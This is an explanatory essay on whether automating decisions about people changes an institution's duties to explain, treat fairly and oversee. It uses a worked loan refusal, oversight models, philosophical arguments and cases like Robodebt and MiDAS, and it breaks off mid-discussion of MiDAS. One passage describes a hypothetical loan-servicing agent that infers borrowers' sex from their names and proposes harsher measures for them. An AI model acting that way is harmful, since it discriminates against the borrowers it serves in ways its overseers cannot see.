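# Do automated decisions increase or reduce the duty to explain, be fair and oversee?

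## What is an automated decision, and what duties come with any decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or largely by software. Banks use such software to accept or refuse borrowers, employers to sift job applicants, welfare agencies to work out who gets which benefits, and online platforms to suspend accounts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal rules back to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

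Much of the debate since then has been about whether an institution owes people more, less, or the same once it hands a decision to software. It is hard to say what automation changes without knowing what a bank or a welfare office already owed people when clerks made all its decisions. It also helps to know how an automated decision is made, because people do more of the deciding than the word "automated" suggests.

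### One loan refusal

A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, and the bank refuses her within minutes. Rijo reduces the process in between to a short chain in which the bank collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The woman then receives a letter. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes in detail how banks build that chain. It is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, writes for its examiners. The text dates from March 2007 and concerns credit cards, but the steps also apply to other loans.

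Long before she applies, the bank chooses the target, which is what the model will predict. Databases don't record creditworthiness directly, so the bank picks a stand-in. For ordinary borrowers, a "bad" account is typically one that fell 90 days or more behind or that the bank wrote off, though the FDIC notes that definitions differ from bank to bank.

A poor choice of target can undermine every later step. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered in American healthcare. Developers had used patients' costs as the target for a programme of extra care. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual interpretation is that the developers picked a bad proxy for need. The textbook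 adds that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs all along, in which case the problem was its goal rather than the developers' choice of target.

Next, the modellers take a sample of past accounts. The FDIC's rule of thumb is at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and lending to them to find out would cost too much, so the modellers make assumptions about them. They then choose a few characteristics that predict repayment from perhaps hundreds, such as past credit performance, current debts and time at the present address. They leave out characteristics the law forbids them to use, such as race. A statistical procedure then assigns points to each possible answer, and the applicant's points add up to her score.

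Some of the data will be wrong. If one of the woman's card issuers never reported her credit limit, the scoring model might use her highest-ever balance instead. She would then appear to have borrowed nearly all she can, and her score would drop.

Say she scores 604 and the bank's cut-off is 620. Most scores only rank people, so management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses from extra defaults. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one borrower in twelve in her score range defaults, that a good loan earns the bank $300 and that a bad one costs it $4,000. Twelve such loans would bring in $3,300 and lose $4,000, so the bank refuses everyone in that range, including the eleven in twelve who would have repaid. If a good loan earned $400 instead, the same twelve would bring in $4,400 and the bank would approve her loan, though neither she nor the default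 rate had changed.

There are exceptions too. Some banks send scores near the line to a member of staff for a closer look, and staff can sometimes override the cut-off in either direction. The FDIC wants them to do so sparingly, on the ground that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. Last, someone at the bank decides how the letter will explain the refusal, within what the law requires. (US credit law treats the refusal as an "adverse action", a term which, as the FDIC sets out, includes a denial or revocation of credit.)

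So the bank's staff chose the target, the sample, the candidate variables, the cut-off and the exceptions, while the software calculated the weights and did the arithmetic.

### Rules, models and agents

The bank could have automated the refusal without any model, by having a computer apply a fixed rule written by a person, such as "refuse anyone with an income below $20,000". According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, automated decision-making need not involve AI or even complex algorithms. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft does not cover systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type.

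Fixed rules are consistent, but they can consistently produce absurd results. The textbook chapter describes an American system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for an amputee who had no feet. A human reading the file would have noticed the problem immediately, but the form had no place to record it.

A predictive model gets its rule from data. It may learn to copy past human judgments, as essay-grading software copies teachers' marks, or to predict an outcome, such as repayment. If a bank trains a model on loan officers' past approvals, the model picks up the officers' prejudices along with their skill. If the bank uses repayment records instead, the model depends on which loans the bank chose to count as "bad".

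The border between a rule and a model can be unclear. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) compares two ways of building a credit scorecard. Both fit the final model with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In one, an algorithm also chooses where to split each variable into bands and selects the variables step by step. In the other, analysts set the bands by their own reasoning. The paper puts the algorithm's banding at level 3a on its scale of inference and the analysts' at level 0. An applicant who saw both finished scorecards might well be unable to tell which one used the algorithm's bands.

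Generative systems, which produce text or other content, and agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps through other software, are a bigger departure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that services loans. It reads repayment histories, drafts reminders, and proposes new terms for some borrowers and account freezes for others. The lender's records have no field for sex, but when the language model chooses the tone of a reminder, it infers from the name that the borrower is probably a woman. The agent then proposes harsh measures more often for the accounts it has labelled this way than for others with equal risk. A bank can list every variable in a scorecard, but it may not know what information went into the result from an agent like this one.

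### Where the human stands

A solely automated decision is made without meaningful human involvement. In decision support, software produces a score or recommendation, but a person formally makes the decision. Many legal duties apply only to solely automated decisions.

A tool meant only to advise staff can in practice end up making the decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It advises institutions whose staff lean heavily on a tool's recommendations to treat the tool as if it operated on its own.

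Engineers and regulators often describe the human's place with the metaphor of a loop:

- With a human in the loop, a loan officer has to approve each refusal before it goes out.
- With a human on the loop, refusals go out by themselves while an officer watches the queue and can step in to stop one.
- With a human over the loop, a credit committee sets the aims and reviews the totals. It may notice that refusals have doubled since spring. It will probably never see the woman's file.

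In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by their causal role. A decision takes effect only if the human in the loop approves it, whereas a human on the loop can intervene to stop a process that otherwise runs without them. If refusals stop when the officer is away, the officer is in the loop. A mandatory sign-off therefore counts as in the loop however routine it has become, even if the officer signs without reading. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles some 300 of an agent's proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

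The vocabulary is inconsistent, so anyone comparing documents should check the definitions. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same thing. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use "human-in-command" alongside "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux would also count periodic review and setting limits in advance as "on the loop".

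Institutions can also combine the arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist overrides a single wrong output while a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. A bank does something similar when it sends only borderline scores to an officer. The officer is in the loop for those cases, and management is over the loop for all cases.

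### What a human decider already owes

If a loan officer at a branch, rather than a computer, reads the woman's file and turns her down, the bank still owes her three things, at least in principle. How far the law enforces each of them varies.

The bank owes her reasons, chiefly so that she can contest errors. If the officer tells her that she is using nearly all her available credit, she can check her credit file, find the missing limit and ask for a correction. If the officer only says "no", the error stays in her file, where the next bank will see it. The bank has to supply a ground that somebody else can test. The officer doesn't have to report their own thinking accurately, which people are bad at. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the textbook chapter quotes, argues that institutions must give reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias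 and error".

The rule behind a decision also needs a reason. The textbook's example is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach can apply this rule without error and explain it truthfully to every disappointed runner, but the selection is still arbitrary because sneaker colour has nothing to do with winning races.

The bank also owes her equal treatment. If the officer at the next desk would have given her the loan on the same file and the same day, something has gone wrong, even if neither officer bears her any ill will. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, on whose work the chapter draws, add that inconsistency makes it hard for people to plan their lives, since they can't tell what would get them the loan next time. Consistency alone isn't enough either, since a bank that turned down every woman would be consistent. The bank therefore also has a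 duty not to discriminate, that is, not to treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex.

The bank also has to supervise the officer, so that someone is accountable for the result. An institution acts only through people, and it can't answer for what they do if it doesn't know what they are doing. In the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), management sets the factors that staff must consider and the records they must keep to support them: the signed application, proof of identity, and evidence of what the borrower can afford.

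Supervision of software has a similar purpose. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes human oversight as supervising a system, assessing its outputs and overriding or suspending it where necessary. It adds that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed. A manager would presumably also stop an officer from making decisions if half of them had to be reversed. Adding a reviewer does not transfer responsibility. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender remains answerable for what its agent does, whoever approved the decision.

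Public bodies usually have greater duties than private firms. A government often has a legal obligation to show a rational basis for its rules, and the textbook chapter links this to monopoly, because a person refused by the state has no other state to try. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* gives the example of a system that works out whether someone is entitled to a social security benefit and how much to pay. A claimant refused that benefit can't apply elsewhere, whereas the woman can at least try another bank.

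Companies, by contrast, are often free to decide badly, or even at random, and in theory competitors with better methods will push them out. That does little for someone who needs a home this year, and few people would tolerate a lender who decided by tossing a coin. According to the chapter, this is because when the stakes are high enough, respect for the people affected requires some justification from anyone with that kind of power over them. This seems right, but it is a moral claim that goes further than the law.

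### Stricter, harder, or easier to detect

People who ask whether automation increases these duties tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the institution owes a stricter duty when it automates a decision. If the woman has a right to human review when software refuses her, but not when an officer does, then the bank owes her more because it automated. UK law works this way. The ICO's draft guidance describes specific requirements and safeguards for significant decisions that organisations take by solely automated means.

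How hard the duty is to meet is a separate question from what the duty requires. The ICO warns that technical complexity, especially in machine learning, can make it hard for an organisation to explain or justify its own decisions. A bank using such a model may owe the woman the same two sentences that the loan officer owed her, but be unable to write them. That difficulty doesn't by itself show that the bank owes her less. A bank whose officers kept no notes would also have struggled to explain its decisions, and hardly anyone would have accepted that as an excuse.

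Automation often makes a breach easier to detect. The ICO lists as one benefit that automated decisions can follow criteria which an organisation can audit and improve. An auditor can rerun 10,000 old applications through a scorecard with one entry changed and count how many outcomes differ. Nobody can do that with fifty loan officers, who get tired, remember the files and behave better when they know they are being tested. A bank that replaces its officers with a scorecard might therefore discriminate less and still face more proven complaints. Those complaints would not show that the scorecard is less fair than the officers were, or that the bank now has greater duties to its applicants.

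## Should a machine be held to a higher standard than a person?

Suppose the bank can't say why its model gave the woman a score of 604. An officer who turned her down on a hunch couldn't have explained the decision either, so it isn't obvious that the bank wrongs her more by using the model than by relying on the officer. On the parity view, machines and people should meet the same standard. Others defend a "double standard", used neutrally here to mean a higher standard for machines. Some lawyers who write about government think good software could justify a lower one.

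Most of the debate is about explanation, since that is where software seems to compare worst with people.

### The case for parity

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the most influential defence of holding machines and people to the same standard. They were responding to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks, models with many layers of calculation whose rules nobody writes by hand. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can't fully explain their decisions either. They support a right to an explanation, but they don't think the explanation has to expose a system's inner workings.

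Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to attack it. In slightly simplified form:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

People explain their decisions by giving practical reasons, according to Zerilli and colleagues. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her choice. A catalogue of her brain states would not help her friends understand it, even if someone could write one. Courts and officials also give practical reasons, and software should do the equivalent by reporting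 which factors counted and how much. The bank would tell the woman that her card balances counted most against her, but it wouldn't have to send her the code.

On this view, the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions need regular independent review, while a certificate for the system might be enough for ranking web pages.

### How opaque are people?

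The first premise depends on evidence about people, such as an experiment Peters (2022) describes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

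Professionals can be biased too. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although most try hard to be impartial. They add that a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent. Their evidence on lending is weaker, consisting of one researcher's remark that human credit checkers favour well-groomed applicants.

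People are also inconsistent with one another. In *Refugee Roulette*, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007) compared asylum decisions in the United States. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the cases can hardly account for a gap that wide.

So the reasons people give can be sincere and still be false, though an applicant can still check them against the facts.

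### The illusion of understanding people

People are opaque too, yet software worries the public more. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions. In three online experiments, each with about 400 participants, people rated how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm makes a certain decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

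| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or algorithm rates risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter or algorithm rates video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist or algorithm reads MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the judge's method lowered the average rating by 2.13 points, while having to explain the algorithm's method lowered it by 0.93. This nearly closed the gap between human judges and the algorithm, but human recruiters were still rated 0.8 points higher than an algorithm.

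Bonezzi and colleagues think that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants who were told that people are good at it overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for the others. Their overestimate for the algorithm barely changed. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion of understanding about doctors in preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants.

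Software can also create an illusion of understanding. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. A bank could presumably reassure its customers by linking to an explanation, even if none of them opened it.

These experiments help to explain why people ask more of software, but they don't settle whether people should, because someone can hold a correct view for a bad reason. The participants also rated judges in general and never saw a judge's written reasons, so the results are weak evidence of how much those reasons convey. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to a stricter standard than people. Young (2022) notes in *Decisions made by human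 experts can be as inscrutable as those made* that this warning depends largely on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone has to demonstrate in each field.

### A person or an office?

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the parity argument's comparison between a model and a single person's mind, because institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's judgment. They use procedures that divide the work among several people and let applicants challenge the result, partly because individual judgment is unreliable. Software that replaces the whole procedure removes those protections.

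Zerilli and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that groups do make their members justify themselves, but that any justification may be enough. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why that person should go first. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue differs from a public committee. They also say that it is lopsided to compare one machine with a group of people. But if the bank has replaced a group of people with one machine, that is the comparison that matters to the woman.

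Another objection is that nobody can sack or fine an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines have no bad motives for punishment to correct. That may be true of the scorecard, but it isn't true of the managers who chose the cut-off with profit in mind. Those managers still need to be accountable, whether a person or a machine applies the cut-off.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

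Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but denies that this makes them as opaque as software, because giving a reason affects what people do next. The tricked participants kept choosing the face they had defended when experimenters later showed them the same pair. Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a policy question, and the reversed view often persisted a week later, especially among people who had argued for it.

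A recruiter who tells an applicant that she lacked experience commits to judging later applicants by the same standard. If the recruiter then hires someone with even less experience, colleagues will complain, which most people try to avoid. So even if inexperience was not the real reason for rejecting her, it can become a real reason in later decisions.

Current explanation software doesn't make a model follow the reasons it reports. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program that attributes those predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The model won't start using age as a result, so the explanation stays false until a programmer notices the error.

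The evidence for this is modest. Sticking to a photograph is easier than sticking to a lending rule across hundreds of files, and Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Self-regulation would also make each officer consistent only with their own past reasons, so two officers in the same office could still differ as much as the judges in Miami.

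More importantly, Peters compares one person with one system, whereas the woman is dealing with a bank. The bank told her that card balances were the reason, and it can test whether that is true of its model and correct the model or the letter if it isn't. Peters's argument implies that the bank should do this check, which it could once leave partly to its officers' consciences, but it doesn't show that the reasons themselves must be any better.

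### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill disputes only the second premise. Even if people and AI systems reveal equally little about how they decide, what remains hidden can differ. Hill argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is stable and similar from person to person because human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do. In the more ordinary case of discrimination, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

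Hill gives little evidence that people decide uniformly, and approval rates that range from 5% to 88% among judges suggest they don't. The kinds of mistake people make may be more uniform than their verdicts. An auditor of loan officers knows to look for prejudice about race, sex or accent, but an auditor of a model may have to look for combinations of factors that nobody has thought of.

Hill's test is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are, and it applies to any decision-maker, human or machine. A simple scorecard that a bank has watched for fifteen years might pass it more easily than a newly hired officer. So the argument supports a stricter standard for new systems, but that argument should weaken as a system builds up a record.

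### What can only be explained by design

Zerilli and colleagues allowed for exceptions to parity. They said a stricter standard would probably be justified if software became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because institutions would otherwise have little reason to adopt the software. They saw no similar case for stricter transparency, since to their knowledge nobody had argued that software could be more transparent than people.

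In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that machines should be held to a higher standard than people. They start from the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The explanation that helps prevent another crash is that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. It doesn't help to say, in everyday terms, that the stability software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down.

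Explaining human behaviour sometimes requires describing how the brain works, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But nobody understands brains well enough to explain most human decisions this way, whereas engineers can often explain software's decisions by describing how it works. If institutions should make consequential decisions as transparent as they reasonably can, they owe more transparency when software decides. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can design algorithms as they like, and so bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another person does.

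The woman's refusal shows how this could matter to an applicant. Suppose the letter says she is using nearly all her available credit. That would be a good practical reason if it were true, but it is false because the model is designed to use a stand-in for her missing credit limit. If an officer had made the decision, she might have uncovered the mistake by asking a few questions. With software, someone has to examine how the model handles missing data.

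In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a further reason, which is that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. This deserves more attention than they give it. Running 10,000 test files past an officer and recording every hesitation would be oppressive as well as impractical, whereas a scorecard can be tested this extensively without violating its privacy, because it has none.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, systems for which no everyday reasons are available. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one for the colour of each pixel. Whether it classifies an image as a dog might depend on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, which corresponds to no belief about dogs that anyone could state. Another program might approximate this quantity in ordinary words, but nobody could check that the approximation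 was faithful. The result can therefore be explained only by the system's design, so they conclude that a double standard is unavoidable here as well.

That conclusion doesn't seem right for loans. A refused applicant would learn nothing from the formula, so it can't replace the reasons the bank owes her. A bank wouldn't keep an officer who could only say "I had a feeling", and holding machines to the same standard would rule out the black box for the same reason. The argument limits which systems the bank may use but doesn't change the standard for the reasons it must give.

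### What explanations are for

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that researchers have paid much less attention to why people should have a right to an explanation than to what explanations are. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers a reason, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their case to those who decide about them and to adapt to the rules.
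2. That interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Opacity seriously threatens the interest, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Providing them comes at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

Vredenburgh means explanations of how a rule produced a result and of what justifies the rule. If the woman knew what the rule was for, she could go beyond correcting her file and argue that the rule shouldn't count a temporary balance from a hospital bill.

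None of these premises is specific to machines. A clerk who refuses people without explanation threatens their self-advocacy just as much, so the argument would also raise the standard for human-run offices that never explained anything. The fourth premise looks the weakest, since the burden of explaining depends on how much accuracy an institution must give up to be explainable, and that varies. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations are sometimes important but reject a general right to them, arguing that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

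### Ten lenders, one model

Creel and Hellman make a stronger case for a stricter duty, which depends on how widely a criterion is used and has little to do with opacity. They are more permissive about individual firms than *When is automated decision making legitimate?* In their view, a lender that uses a pointless criterion hurts its own profits but doesn't, for that reason alone, wrong the people it refuses. But when many lenders apply the same criterion, it can shut someone out of borrowing altogether. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which a pointless criterion lacks and even a profitable one may not provide.

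Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. The chance that all ten refuse a particular sound applicant is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share a model. The table also shows cases in between, assuming that different models make independent errors and that 100,000 sound applicants each apply to all ten lenders.

| Separate models among the ten lenders | Chance that all ten refuse a sound applicant | Sound applicants shut out everywhere |
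|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | practically none |

The lenders make 100,000 wrongful refusals in every row. With ten separate models, about 65,000 people get at least one wrongful refusal, and nearly all of them can borrow from another lender. With one model, 10,000 people get ten refusals each. An auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. Standard fairness tests might also miss the problem, because the excluded people need not share a race, sex or other protected trait.

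Human errors aren't independent either. Loan officers in the same town may share a prejudice, and they may all read the same faulty credit file, so one in ten billion understates the chance that they all make the same mistake. Buying models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors. Creel and Hellman warn that models trained on the same data tend to misjudge the same people.

Zerilli and colleagues do not think scale justifies a higher standard for machines in particular. They point out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and argue that greater impact raises the stakes and the standard for any decider, human or machine. But they thereby concede most of the argument from scale, because on their reasoning a model shared by ten lenders should meet a higher standard than any one loan officer.

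Deciding who should act is harder, because no single lender shuts anyone out on its own. Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up monopolies and adding some randomness to decisions. Lenders could also reassess refused applicants using a different method. If each lender reversed half of its wrongful refusals this way, independently of the others, the number of people shut out by a shared model would fall from 10,000 to about 10.

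### Could good software owe fewer reasons?

Some people think automation should lower the standard. They argue that institutions have to give reasons largely because doing so keeps decisions accurate and consistent. If software makes decisions accurate and consistent directly, and keeps a record that others can check, institutions have less need to give reasons.

Lord Sales (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets out the advantages behind this argument in *Information Law and Automated Governance*. He cites research showing that the Durham police's tool predicted reoffending better than experienced officers. Software can also apply one rule to every benefits or immigration case, whereas an official can't compare each case with every past one. Programmers can also make the software leave an audit trail. But Sales treats these as possible advantages that depend on good design, and sets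 them against the risks of opacity, error and loss of respect for the individual.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an American agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That explanation may be enough to justify the system, but it won't tell a claimant why she in particular lost her benefit.

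Greater accuracy does not make up for a lack of reasons. If software halved the rate of wrongful refusals from 10% to 5%, 5,000 of every 100,000 sound applicants would avoid a mistake, which is a large benefit. Another 5,000 would still be wrongly refused, and without reasons they would struggle to find out. An audit trail helps them only if someone uses it to review their cases.

Sales also describes a case in which the UK tax authority in effect asked for a lower standard. In *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), a taxpayer had entered a loss in a free-text space on a tax return instead of the expected box. The authority argued that a computer would read each box separately, so the return contained a deliberate inaccuracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a document in English has the same meaning when a computer reads it.

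### Is there a right to a human decision?

Better explanations wouldn't satisfy people who object to having a machine decide about them at all. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines can't currently incorporate emotion, morality or value judgments, which they consider essential to decisions about people's welfare. They warn that adding a human may not fix this, because attention can shift to whatever the software measures.

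Sales bases the legal version of the concern on dignity. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), Lord Reed drew on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that applying a law to people means respecting them as "beings capable of explaining themselves". A prisoner may therefore be entitled to an oral hearing even if it would not change the result. Sales doubts that every decision engages dignity in this way. Few drivers are affronted by an automatic fine when a camera catches them on a double yellow line, provided they can contest it.

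The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq finds that such a right is not justified in general by accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment or effects on others. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". That would help with wrong predictions, but it would not give a hearing to a prisoner who wants one.

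The dignity argument nonetheless supports less than its defenders sometimes want. It requires that someone listen to the prisoner and be able to respond, and a human who signs off refusals without reading them does neither. It also allows software to make the first decision. Sales describes a staged system in which a dissatisfied person first fills in a more detailed form for the software to reprocess, then goes to a human if still aggrieved. A hearing about a parking fine can come after the decision, but a parole hearing probably has to come before it, because so much depends on what the prisoner says.

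Existing law sometimes requires a human decider simply because of how a statute is worded. In *Khan Properties v HMRC*, a British tribunal ruled that a computer couldn't validly issue a £100 penalty for a late tax return, because the statute called for an officer's decision. Parliament then changed the law, which shows that a right based on such wording can be lost when the statute is amended.

### Which arguments make the duty stricter?

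One way to sort these arguments is to imagine a person with the same worrying feature as the software. If ten banks sent all their applications to one officer, people would want that officer to meet a higher standard than usual. The shared-error argument therefore depends on how many banks rely on one decision-maker, whether human or machine. It still supports a stricter duty in practice, because a bank that replaces its own officers with a shared model makes the model's mistakes harder for applicants to escape. Hill's argument would also apply to a person, since a bank should watch a new officer more closely when nobody knows that officer's habits.

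The argument for opening up the design depends much more on the decision-maker being a machine. Even if scientists could read an officer's brain, the officer would have a right to refuse. The bank chose its model's design and can often inspect it at reasonable cost without invading anybody's privacy, so it has little excuse for not looking. Auditors and courts will use that access more than applicants will, but the woman benefits if an auditor or court finds the rule about missing credit limits.

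Under the arguments from self-regulation, black boxes and dignity, the standard stays the same, but what the bank must do to meet it changes. The bank has to give the woman reasons that it sticks to, and let her answer them. A conscientious officer did much of this in an ordinary conversation. Her right to human review under UK law formally puts a stricter duty on the bank, but in substance it may only restore the conversation she would have had with that officer.

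## What happened when automation was allowed to lower the standard?

Some governments have in practice let software take people's money on weaker grounds than an official would need, though hardly any have announced this as a policy. Those that let this happen automated a step in which staff used to establish a fact, then treated the software's output as the fact. Courts, auditors and official inquiries have examined four such cases in detail: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon software. In all four, an institution demanded money from people, many of whom owed nothing or far less than it claimed.

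### Robodebt: earnings in weeks without work

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* traces the scheme to a 2015 budget measure to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid since mid-2010. The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Officials therefore used income averaging, dividing the year's earnings equally among its 26 fortnights.

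Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims a benefit from January to June. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
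| Benefit due, using actual earnings | – | A$500 |
| Benefit due, using averaged earnings | – | A$100 |

For someone who reported everything correctly, averaging produces an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or a debt of A$5,200. It also halves their earnings for July to December, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because they claimed nothing in those months.

The method works for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one, as an expert who wrote a report for the royal commission explained in The Conversation. Students were especially at risk of errors because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

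A department would normally have to establish that a debt exists before demanding repayment. Under Robodebt, the government relied on a person's averaged income unless they disproved it, which could mean finding payslips from a casual job several years earlier. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The scheme's flaw was known before the royal commission. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking supervisor, notes, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Meanwhile, tribunals had struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.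 The commission also heard that officials had ignored legal warnings. A Federal Court case in 2019 finally established that the scheme was unlawful.

Redress took much longer. A settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that group members received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, to be shared by about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly collected.

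### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency accused people of fraud using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. According to the claimants' account in a federal appeals court's judgment, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and recorded a finding of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days.

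Fraud differs from a mistake because it requires an intention to deceive. Someone who doesn't answer a questionnaire hasn't shown that intention, and may not even have seen the questionnaire. The agency had stopped gathering evidence of intent.

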